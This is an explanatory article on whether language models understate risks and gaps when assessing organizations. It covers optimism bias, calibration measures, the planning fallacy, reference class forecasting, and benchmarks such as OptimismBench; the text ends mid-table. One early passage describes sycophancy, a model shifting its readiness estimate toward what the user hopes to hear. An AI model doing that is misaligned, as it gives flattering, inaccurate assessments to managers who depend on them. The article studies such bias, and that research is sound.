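# Do language models understate risks and gaps when they assess an organization?

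## What it means for an assessment to understate risk

People now use large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to assess organizations. They ask whether a project will finish on time, whether a plan is sound, or whether a company meets a regulation. In a typical request, a manager uploads the firm's security policies and asks whether the firm is ready for next month's audit. The benchmark *ReCon* (2026) tests eight freely downloadable models on almost exactly this task. The models check security policies against ISO 27002:2022, an international standard for information security, and the consensus of human experts serves as the answer key.

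An assessment understates risk when it makes an organization look safer, readier or likelier to succeed than it is. Suppose the manager gets back a 90% chance of passing, a list of gaps (requirements the firm does not meet), a severity rating for each gap and a short summary. Each part can mislead on its own:

- The 90% can be too high.
- The list can omit a gap. Nobody at the firm has ever tested the backups, and the reply never mentions it.
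- The list can include the untested backups but rate them "low" where an auditor would see a major failing.
- The probability, the list and the ratings can all be right while the summary speaks of a solid foundation with some room to strengthen backup procedures, which a busy reader will take for a yes.

Researchers who study one part of understatement learn little about the others. They can check probabilities against outcomes and compare one list of risks and gaps with another. Softened wording is harder to score because it has no natural unit of measurement.

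### Optimism bias and its look-alikes

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to rate good outcomes as more likely, or bad ones as less likely, than they are. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, applies the term to planners, whose projects typically cost more, take longer and deliver less than they anticipated. The related planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating a task even when similar tasks have overrun. Because optimism bias is systematic, it has to be judged over many forecasts. If a model assesses a hundred firms and its average forecast is ten percentage points above the share that pass, it has an optimism bias, but a forecast that is ten points too high for one firm may just be due to chance.

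People tend to judge bad events less likely to happen to themselves than to the average person. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, point out that statistical artifacts can produce this pattern from unbiased answers, though psychologists treated it for decades as proof of unrealistic optimism. They ran five studies that controlled for the artifacts and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people even overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. The older method compared estimates only with each other, not with what actually happened.

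Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's accuracy supports, and it can make an assessment too favorable or too unfavorable. A model is overconfident if it gives firms a 95% chance of passing and 80% pass, or if it gives them a 5% chance and 20% pass. The first error favors the firms and the second counts against them, so a model that makes both may show no tilt on average. Medical statisticians measure tilt and overconfidence separately. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that comparing the average predicted risk with the overall event rate shows whether predictions run too high or too low, while a "calibration slope" below 1 suggests that they are too extreme, meaning too close to 0 and 100%. A model for predicting coronary artery disease had both faults when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. It generally overestimated risk,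 and its slope was 0.63.

Sycophancy is shifting an answer toward what the user seems to want or believe. The manager who writes "we have worked hard on this and I think we're ready" gets 90%, while a colleague who uploads the same files and writes "I suspect this is a mess" gets 55%. The direction of the shift depends on who is asking, so a buyer hoping to lower the firm's price might get a report that is far too gloomy.

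Then there is plain lack of skill. A model that confuses two sections of a policy will pass some requirements the firm fails and fail some that it meets. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separate this kind of failure from bias with an example about two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters must give the chance of two heads, which is 25%:

- Someone who knows nothing more and always answers 25% has no bias and no noise, only missing information.
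- Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 36%, and will be too high in the long run. That is bias.
- Someone who hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first of the two will answer 0% or 50% at random. These answers average 25%, so there is no bias, but they are full of noise.

Their statistical model puts the same idea on a continuous scale. A hidden quantity determines whether an event happens, and each forecaster has an impression of it. Bias is the difference between the average impression and the average of the quantity, information is the covariance between the two, and noise is the remaining variance in the impression. Estimating these requires forecasts of many events. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias for a single event "difficult, arguably impossible", so a manager with one optimistic report cannot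 tell which of them produced the optimism. They also found, in data from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, that training meant to remove bias helped mostly by reducing noise. A correction can therefore make forecasts more accurate while leaving much of the bias in place.

### Measures with and without a sign

Signed error is the estimate minus the true value. If a firm is 60% ready and the model estimates 75%, the signed error is +15 points. A positive error means the estimate is too favorable if the number measures something good, such as readiness, but too gloomy if it measures something bad, such as cost or the chance of a data breach.

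Many common measures of error don't show its direction. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), models and legal experts rated 120 excerpts of technical documentation for compliance with the European Union's AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had similar mean absolute errors, 0.458 and 0.475. This measure is the average distance from the median expert rating in either direction. Their mean signed differences were −0.225 and +0.242. On average, Gemini was stricter than the experts, while Grok showed leniency, meaning that it rated the documents as more compliant than the experts did. A company that compared the two models only on absolute error would miss this difference.

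Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% should happen. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compute by sorting forecasts into ten bins:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |f − p|

Here n is the number of forecasts in a bin, N the total, f the share of events in the bin that happened and p the average forecast. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the error doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. If 60% of firms pass, a model that always forecasts 70% has an error of 0.10, and so does one that always forecasts 50%. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) also object in *OptimismBench* that a model with a given calibration error could be uniformly optimistic, uniformly pessimistic or neither.

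Restoring the sign would not always be enough to find optimism, because someone must also mark which answers are the good ones. Turtel and colleagues, who tested models on questions drawn from the news, give the example of whether US consumer prices will rise by at least 4.0% over a year. A model that leans toward "yes" here is leaning toward bad news.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 90% forecast that a firm will pass scores 0.01 if it passes and 0.81 if it fails, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. The score needs a baseline for comparison, because a forecaster can do fairly well by ignoring every detail and always stating the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in similar cases. Li, Li and Cong (2026) found in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*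 that this strategy scored 0.216 on one set of prediction-market questions. A model has to score lower than that on the same questions before we can credit it with learning anything from their details.

A standard decomposition, which Li and colleagues use, splits the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes split. None of these terms shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Suppose each firm has a 60% chance of passing an audit. A model that always predicts 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.28, of which 0.24 is irreducible uncertainty and 0.04 is the square of its 20-point error. A model that always predicts 40% has the same expected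 score, even though the first model would send unready firms into audits and the second would hold back ready ones.

The basic measures for a list of gaps are recall (the share of real gaps that the model finds) and precision (the share of reported gaps that are real). Researchers often combine them into F1, their harmonic mean.

### Twenty requirements, two reports

In a hypothetical audit, a firm fails 8 of 20 equally weighted requirements, so its true readiness is 60%. Two models read the same files.

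| | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps reported | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Of these, real | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Real gaps missed | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readiness | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Signed error | 0 | +15 points | 0 |
| Recall | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Model A overstates readiness by 15 points. Model B gets the score exactly right, but only because its four false alarms cancel its four misses. Both models miss half of the gaps. The signed error in readiness equals missed gaps minus false alarms, divided by the number of requirements, which gives (4 − 1)/20 for A and (4 − 4)/20 for B. A's list has higher precision because it contains fewer false alarms. A manager who trusts B enters the audit with four unknown gaps and has also spent time repairing four things that were fine.

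The same problem occurs in real evaluations. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) compares a system that looks for gaps under the AI Act with other methods, including a language model given a few worked examples in its prompt. The language model scored a perfect 1.000 at identifying which areas had gaps, but its F1 fell to 0.533 when it had to name the type of gap.

This arithmetic counts the firm as compliant wherever the model reports no gap, so a model that read nothing and reported nothing would put the firm at 100% ready. An inattentive model that misses many gaps and raises few false alarms will therefore look optimistic even if it has no tendency to favor good news. Telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as the model's stated probabilities or severity ratings. The count of gaps also ignores severity, so the table would not show that A was much the safer adviser if its four misses were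 trivial and B's were serious enough to fail an audit.

### What counts as the truth

The example stipulated that 8 requirements were unmet. Real studies need a source for the true answer, and what they can prove depends heavily on that source.

Some scenarios are invented, so there is no true answer to compare an assessment with, but researchers can still test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Cho and Koshiyama ask separately for the chance that something succeeds and the chance that it fails, and turn any departure from a total of 100% into a signed score they call Skew. If a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, at least one answer must be wrong, though the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Answers that total 100% can still be inaccurate. If a startup has even odds, a model that gives it a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance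 of failure is consistent but 40 points too optimistic.

An experimenter can also plant defects in a document and count how many the model finds. *FLAWS* (2025) started with 623 scientific papers, used two language models to write errors that would invalidate a claim, and filtered out the unsuitable errors. This is probably the cleanest way to measure recall, because the experimenter knows where every planted error is. Someone still has to decide whether a reviewer's comment describes the planted error, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses another language model for this. Precision is harder to measure because a paper may contain real errors that nobody planted, so a comment that matches no planted error may still be right. The benchmark also covers systems that give only their 5 to 10 most important comments per paper, and it says that recall of planted errors might not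 capture the full value of these systems. Success on planted errors also may not carry over to finding gaps in real firms.

Expert ratings come closer to what the manager wants to know, but they can only show that a model is more lenient than a particular group of experts, not that the experts are right. Marino and colleagues had three people with legal training rate each excerpt and measured agreement of 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which they consider too low for strong conclusions. One annotator leaned 0.917 points toward strictness and another 0.600 points toward leniency. Both figures are larger than the difference between Gemini or Grok and the median expert score, so I would not put much weight on the direction of either model's error by itself. For one credit-scoring system, the experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5, so a model that answered 1 would count as four points too strict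 against the median of 5, even though it agreed exactly with one of the experts.

Later outcomes are the best test of a probability, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion. The test requires many cases, since a firm with a true 75% chance of passing still fails one time in four. It also requires a model that has not already seen the outcomes. Li and colleagues count questions settled on or after June 30, 2025 as new to their models, yet they list training cutoffs of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so these models may have recalled some answers rather than forecast them. In audits, a warning can also change the outcome. If the manager reads the report, fixes the gaps and passes, an accurate low forecast looks too pessimistic.

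Even so, a long record of outcomes can reveal a systematic bias that a single case cannot. *The Green Book 2026* tells public bodies to keep such a record for their own plans by measuring the average difference between the costs, results and durations that past appraisals anticipated and the actual ones.

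## Human planning errors and their correction from past projects

People who plan projects usually expect them to go better than they do. Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s, and their findings may help predict the errors of language models, which learn from text that people wrote. The research also led to a well-known remedy, which is to correct a plan using the results of similar past projects.

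### Inside and outside views

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. Forecasting from the details of the case is called taking the inside view, and forecasting from the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view.

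Kahneman and Tversky trace the planning fallacy to neglect of the outside view. A building will be finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each problem may be unlikely, but if ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is about 40%. People judge poorly how small risks add up, so a plan can seem safe because each step does. Adding a margin for slippage rarely helps enough, because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original. Kahneman and Tversky recommend asking how long similar projects usually take.

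Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members each wrote down how many months they thought the project would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

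The expert already knew the record but still wrote down an optimistic number. Kahneman and Tversky compare errors like this to visual illusions, which persist even when the viewer knows about them. They add that intense involvement in a case and detailed knowledge of it can keep people from seeing that other cases are relevant.

### What students predicted and what they did

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared predictions with recorded finishing dates. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were working on an honors thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit it, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

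| Prediction | Days predicted | Days taken | Students finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

More than half of the students missed even their worst-case date. The average times cover only the 33 who finished. Four others had still not submitted two semesters later, so the averages understate how late the group was.

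For a duration, a negative signed error means that the prediction was too short, and therefore too favorable. The best estimates had an average signed error of −21.6 days and an average absolute error of 22.6 days, so nearly all of the error was in one direction. The worst-case predictions had an average signed error of only −6.9 days, but their average absolute error was 23.2 days. Predicting the worst case removed most of the bias but did not make the predictions more accurate on average, because some students now predicted too long a time while others still predicted too short a time. The best estimates still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who predicted longer times generally took longer.

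In a second study, 104 students named tasks that they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. The students predicted that schoolwork would take 5.8 days on average, but it took 10.7. Other tasks took 9.2 days rather than the predicted 5.0. On average, the students were 74% sure that they would finish their schoolwork by the predicted time, but only 37% did. Buehler and colleagues had told half of the students that their predictions would be checked for accuracy. These students were just as optimistic as the rest, which counts against the idea that people give hopeful dates only to make a good impression.

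A third study asked students to think aloud while they made a prediction. Plans for the task made up 71% of their thoughts, past experience 7% and possible problems 3%. The students also attributed their own past lateness to more temporary and specific causes than a friend's, which makes an old failure seem irrelevant to the next task. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that researchers have found underestimation in many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

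### Judging someone else's project

Buehler and colleagues also tested whether people are as optimistic about others as about themselves. Forty-one students had predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer tutorial that was due in one or two weeks. Another 123 students, the observers, each received information about one of the 41, including the deadline and the person's own prediction, and then predicted when that person would finish.

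The students doing the tutorial predicted it would take them 5.5 days on average, but it took 6.8. Their observers predicted 8.5. On average, then, the students underestimated the time by 1.3 days and the observers overestimated it by 1.7. The observers' average absolute error was also larger, at 2.7 days compared with 1.8 for the students, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that observers considered the person's past performance, which 48% of them mentioned, compared with 2.4% of the people doing the task. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible problems. But one group of observers saw only the person's plans and thoughts, not their history, and still predicted 8.0 days. Buehler and colleagues suggest that planners are absorbed in working out how to finish, while observers judge whether a prediction is credible.

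This was a single study of a small task, and Buehler and colleagues do not expect observers to always be too pessimistic. The students finished the tutorial much earlier than they usually finish such work. If a task finishes later than usual, an observer who relies on past completion times will be too optimistic.

A language model that assesses a company's project is in the observer's position, since it didn't make the plan and won't have to carry it out. People's optimism about their own tasks therefore does not by itself predict that a model will be optimistic about other people's, and a strict analogy with the observers would predict the opposite. The analogy is loose, though, because a model that has just read 200 pages of a planner's documents has plenty of the detail that Kahneman and Tversky thought could lead people to overlook the record of other cases. The observers who saw only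 plans were also slightly more optimistic than those who saw past results, so the choice of documents a manager uploads may affect the model's assessment. An AI agent forecasting how long its own work will take is closer to the thesis students, and a later section covers such forecasts.

### Overruns in large projects

The best-known data on organizations come from public works. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion. They measured each cost overrun as the actual cost minus the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate, after removing inflation. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Roads had the smallest average overrun, at 20.4%, followed by bridges and tunnels at 33.8% and rail at 44.7%.

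Overruns varied widely between projects. The standard deviation for bridges and tunnels was 62 percentage points, nearly twice the average overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found no sign that estimates had improved over 70 years.

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose a city approves a bridge at 100 million, signs a contract for 130 million and pays 143 million. The overrun is 43% measured from approval but only 10% measured from the contract. *Make or Break* points out that studies differ in which estimate they use, and that overruns are larger when measured from the decision to build than from the award of the contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured from the decision to build.

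Flyvbjerg and colleagues discuss two objections to that baseline. One is that early estimates are bound to be rough. The other is that the comparison is unfair because projects change after approval. For example, the Los Angeles Blue Line, a light rail project, gained safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences, and was arguably no longer the project in the original estimate. They reply that decision-makers rely on the early estimate, and that promoters often leave out foreseeable costs, such as safety work, to get a project approved.

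The argument resumed in 2018, when Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui published a paper intended to debunk the 2002 claims. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied with *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, which lists five good practices and bad ones such as mixing baselines and price levels, removing outliers and using invalid data from consultancies. They accused Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui of violating all five good practices. Love and two co-authors published a rejoinder in 2019.

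The baseline for measuring a cost overrun should match the decision being made. A manager deciding whether to start a project needs to know how far costs rise after approval, while one who has already signed a contract needs to know how far they rise after signing. Likewise, researchers who give a language model a plan at the approval stage should judge its forecast against the overrun measured from approval, not the smaller one measured from the contract.

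### Optimism, deception and selection

Kahneman and Tversky's account suggests that planners are honest but mistaken. In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected honest error as the main cause of the overruns because they thought it implausible that a whole profession would fail to learn from the same mistake for 70 years. That argument is weaker than it looks, because Kahneman and Tversky had noted that the planning fallacy often occurs even when underestimation is penalized, and the students at Waterloo kept making optimistic predictions despite remembering earlier failures.

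Flyvbjerg and colleagues preferred the explanation that promoters deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. Cities in the United States compete for limited federal transit money, so a city that gives an honest estimate can lose its grant. Martin Wachs interviewed officials, consultants and planners, who described having to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost forecast and raised its passenger forecast to please a local politician. The Channel Tunnel's 1987 prospectus for investors gave 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances, but the tunnel eventually cost twice the forecast.

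These cases show that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun it explains. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof. In a more moderate 2006 article, Flyvbjerg treated the two explanations as complementary, arguing that honest optimism matters most where political pressure is low and deception where it is high.

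Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that overruns can appear even when estimates are honest and correct on average. Suppose that four bridges would each cost 100 million, and that engineers honestly estimate 80, 90, 110 and 120 million, which averages to the true cost. If the government builds the two with the lowest estimates, it will see overruns of 25% and 11%. It won't discover that the other two estimates were too high, because it never builds those bridges.

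Their mathematical model makes the argument general. Let X be a project's true payoff and Y the forecast, and suppose that the forecasts are right on average, so that E(Y − X) = 0. If a higher forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead, the average forecast error among the chosen projects is positive:

E(Y − X | chosen) > 0

The gap grows as the selection becomes stricter. Eliasson and Fosgerau illustrated this by simulating a planner who chose the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios from 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments. Plausible amounts of random error were enough to produce a large bias among the chosen projects.

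This undermines a central argument of the 2002 paper, which is that honest errors should be scattered around zero. That should be true across all proposals, but a database of finished projects contains only the proposals that won. Eliasson and Fosgerau say there is substantial evidence of deception, but argue that an average overrun does not prove it.

If planners deliberately set the figures in a business case too low, a model that trusts those figures will repeat the error even if it has no optimism bias of its own. Selection can also mislead the people who evaluate a model. Suppose a company uses a model to score 20 proposals and funds the three highest-scoring ones. Those three will tend to disappoint even if the model's scores were right on average across all 20, so a check that covers only funded projects could find an optimism bias where there is none.

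### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate with the recorded outcomes of similar projects. It doesn't require anyone to know why past estimates were wrong. Flyvbjerg describes three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past, similar projects. It has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new project.
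2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

Suppose that a company estimates the cost of a new payroll system at 10 million. It has records of ten comparable projects and divides the actual cost of each by its original estimate. In order, the ratios are:

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.5

Half of the projects had a ratio of 1.2 or below and half had 1.3 or above. The midpoint is 1.25, so the company has even odds of staying within a budget of 12.5 million. If it will accept only a 20% risk of an overrun, it uses 1.6, the ratio that eight of the ten projects did not exceed, and budgets 16 million.

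The average ratio is 1.39, which is higher than the midpoint because one project cost two and a half times its estimate. A company that runs many projects of this size should therefore expect to spend an average of about 13.9 million on each. If it budgeted 12.5 million per project, it would probably run short, because the large overruns outweigh the small savings.

Ten projects are also too few to estimate a 20% risk precisely. If the new project is like a random draw from the same population, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the 11 positions below, between or above the ten old ratios. Three of those positions are above the eighth ratio, so the chance of exceeding 16 million is about 3 in 11, or 27%. To bring that chance below 20%, the company would have to use the ninth ratio and budget 19 million.

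The method that Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1977 gives more weight to the expert's view of the particular case. After choosing a class and estimating its distribution, the expert makes an intuitive prediction and judges how accurate such predictions tend to be. The final step moves the prediction toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

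The correction uses r, the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. The publisher thinks they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into a rough r of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). The corrected forecast is the average plus 0.6 of the 8,000-copy gap, or 8,800 copies. It would be the average itself if the publisher had no predictive skill (r = 0), and the original 12,000 if their skill were perfect (r = 1).

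In principle, this correction also deals with the selection effect, because it lowers the most attractive estimates the most. The three-step version accounts for the particular case differently, through the company's own estimate of 10 million, which reflects the details of the payroll system. The ratios then correct for the usual error in such estimates. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) states the underlying assumption that the new project will do no better or worse than similar ones did. Planners can adjust the result if they have strong evidence that their project is different, but the adjustment may reintroduce the original bias.

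### Use by governments

In its 2003 revision of the Green Book, the British Treasury referred to a "demonstrated, systematic, tendency for project appraisers to be overly optimistic." It told appraisers to adjust their estimates of costs, benefits and duration, preferably using data from past projects. The Department for Transport then commissioned Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out the adjustments, known as uplifts. From August 2004, local authorities applying for transport funding had to take these uplifts into account. The American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005.

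The table sets the uplifts in Flyvbjerg's article beside the average overruns from the 2002 study.

| Project type | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

A road estimated at £100 million thus needs a budget of £115 million for even odds of staying within it, or £132 million for a 20% risk of overrun, the level the department was typically willing to accept. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% figure for investors with many projects, on the grounds that savings on some can cover overruns on others. This seems too low, because the average overrun in the table is higher than the 50% uplift for all three types, as in the payroll example. If future bridges and tunnels overran as much as those in the 2002 study, a government that added 23% to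 each estimate would run short by about 11% of the original total.

Flyvbjerg could give only a range of 10% to 200% for IT projects, because no probability distribution was available. This makes it hard to correct a forecast for a new software system. The method needs the records that the 2026 Green Book calls for public bodies to keep.

### How well the correction works

Overruns are much better documented than the accuracy of corrected forecasts, at least in the works that founded the method. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. Flyvbjerg found no reference class forecasts among the several hundred transport forecasts he and his colleagues had reviewed, so he could not use them to compare the method with conventional ones. Applying an average uplift to the same projects it was calculated from removes their average error by construction,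 so a real test has to use new projects.

Flyvbjerg cites an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. When researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, the average rating was 20% lower. The reminder of relevant facts reduced the optimism but did not remove it.

Buehler and colleagues tested this more closely with 123 students and the computer tutorial. One group only predicted when they would finish it. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar work. A third group did the same recall, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern and described how that might happen.

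| Group | Days predicted | Days taken | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | −1.3 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

Recalling past projects did little to reduce the students' optimism unless they had to connect those projects to the current task. When they made that connection, the optimism disappeared, but the average size of their errors barely changed. Bias training for geopolitical forecasters, described in the previous section, instead mostly reduced noise. Anyone who tests a correction on a language model should therefore report both bias and noise.

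Removing bias can be worthwhile even if it does not make individual forecasts more accurate. In the third group, 60% of the students finished by their predicted date, compared with 29% of those who only made a prediction. That difference would matter to a manager who has promised a customer a date.

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was a review of Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 in October 2004. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk. It warned that even these figures were probably low, because the project had not yet reached the stage for which the uplifts were designed. Edinburgh's tramway opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost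 of £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The route that opened was not identical to the one Arup had reviewed, so the costs are not directly comparable. The uplifts correctly raised the estimate, but seem to have raised it far too little.

Uplifts have other limits. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that adding the same percentage to every project leaves their ranking unchanged, so it cannot improve the choice between them, though it can make the total budget more realistic. Flyvbjerg warns that contractors may spend a generous reserve because it is available, in which case the forecast itself helps to raise the cost. He also doubts that promoters who deliberately understate costs will adopt the method voluntarily, and he recommends independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts.

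### Choosing the class

The result depends on which past projects go into the reference class. Suppose four of the ten projects in the payroll example were software systems, with ratios of 1.3, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.5, and the other six were office renovations. If the midpoint is 1.75 for the software projects and 1.05 for the renovations, the budget at even odds is 17.5 million using the first group and 10.5 million using the second. The combined figure of 12.5 million fits neither group well, but four software projects are a small basis for a budget.

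Kahneman and Tversky describe the same trade-off for a publisher, who could compare a new book with other books by its author, books on its topic or hardcover novels in general. A broad class provides more data but may be too varied for a meaningful comparison. They suggest predicting a percentage overrun instead of a total cost, because planners may be unrealistic in similar ways even when their projects use different technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice of class a matter of "both art and science" and says that finding good projects with valid data is the hardest part of the method.

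The choice also leaves room for the optimism that the method is meant to remove. A manager who wants the payroll system approved can argue that the 2.5 was an outlier and that the renovations are relevant because the same department ran them. Relying on past experience can also make predictions too pessimistic. The tutorial students remembered usually finishing their work about one day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial much earlier than that. Predictions based only on those memories would have been too late.

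The ten ratios compare actual costs with the company's own estimates, so they correct the company's usual error, not a language model's. Suppose the model reads the same plan, allows for the usual overruns and predicts 13 million. Multiplying that by 1.25 gives 16.25 million, which counts the overruns twice. Correcting the model's estimate this way requires a record of its past forecasts and the actual outcomes. The alternative is to give the model the base rate before it answers, which the section on prompts covers.

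## Paired-question experiments on invented scenarios

*The Futures Too Bright* (Liu and Kirshner, 2024), an early experiment on optimism in language models, found that GPT-4's forecasts about individual people were too positive. The optimism shrank when Liu and Kirshner gave GPT-4 the same data but described the task as predicting something other than a person. Since the data were the same, the description must have affected the forecasts. They traced at least part of the optimism to GPT-4's ability to build a positive story from qualitative information. A company's project falls somewhere between the two cases, because a plan is not a person but usually names the people who will carry it out.

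A broader survey from the same year suggests that optimism was one of the weaker biases in models of that time. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using paired questions set in 200 management scenarios. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. The highest average was 0.54, for information bias, which is seeking more information even when it can't affect the decision. Optimism bias ranked 24th by average score and the planning fallacy 26th.

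### OptimismBench

For OptimismBench, Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each about academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a neighborhood clothing store is thinking of selling online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering that way. The model estimates the chance that the online channel becomes profitable and, in a separate request, the chance that it does not. Skew is the departure of the two answers from a total of 100%:

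Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model gives the store a 60% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, its Skew is +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They asked 16 models each question several times and dropped answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals.

Fourteen models had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The other two averaged below zero: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged +6.1.

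These scores are stable. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores differed about five times as much between models as between languages, and Sonnet stayed between −7.7 and −9.1 in every language. The signs also stayed the same when the instructions or the randomness of the output changed, and when a warning about optimism was added (see the section on prompts). The sizes of the scores are less certain, because they depend on the choice of scenarios. Cho and Koshiyama replaced scenarios on which the models barely disagreed, and reviewed the wording of those whose two answers added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% on average.

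### Why Skew does not measure optimism

The formula for Skew can be rearranged:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Success and failure now count the same way in the score, so swapping the two answers doesn't change it. GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing. Its Skew was −8, and Cho and Koshiyama present the response as pessimistic. A model that gave a 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of failing would also score −8. The answers of 70% and 15% for the startup in the first section give a score of −15.

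A little algebra shows what went wrong. Let *e* be the error in the success estimate and *f* the error in the failure estimate, each measured as the estimate minus the true chance. Because the two true chances total 100%, they drop out of the formula:

Skew = e + f

An optimist overrates success and underrates failure, so *e* is positive, *f* is negative, and they cancel. Measuring optimism requires subtracting them instead:

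Optimism = (e − f) / 2

This is the average error after converting both answers to chances of success. A model whose answers are both 15 points too high has a Skew of +30 but is not optimistic on balance.

Nobody can calculate *e* and *f* for invented scenarios, because the true chances don't exist. Models that answered the same scenarios can still be compared by averaging each model's success estimate with 100 minus its failure estimate. The last column of the table is calculated from the figures Cho and Koshiyama report for six models.

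| Model | Success estimate | Failure estimate | Skew | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
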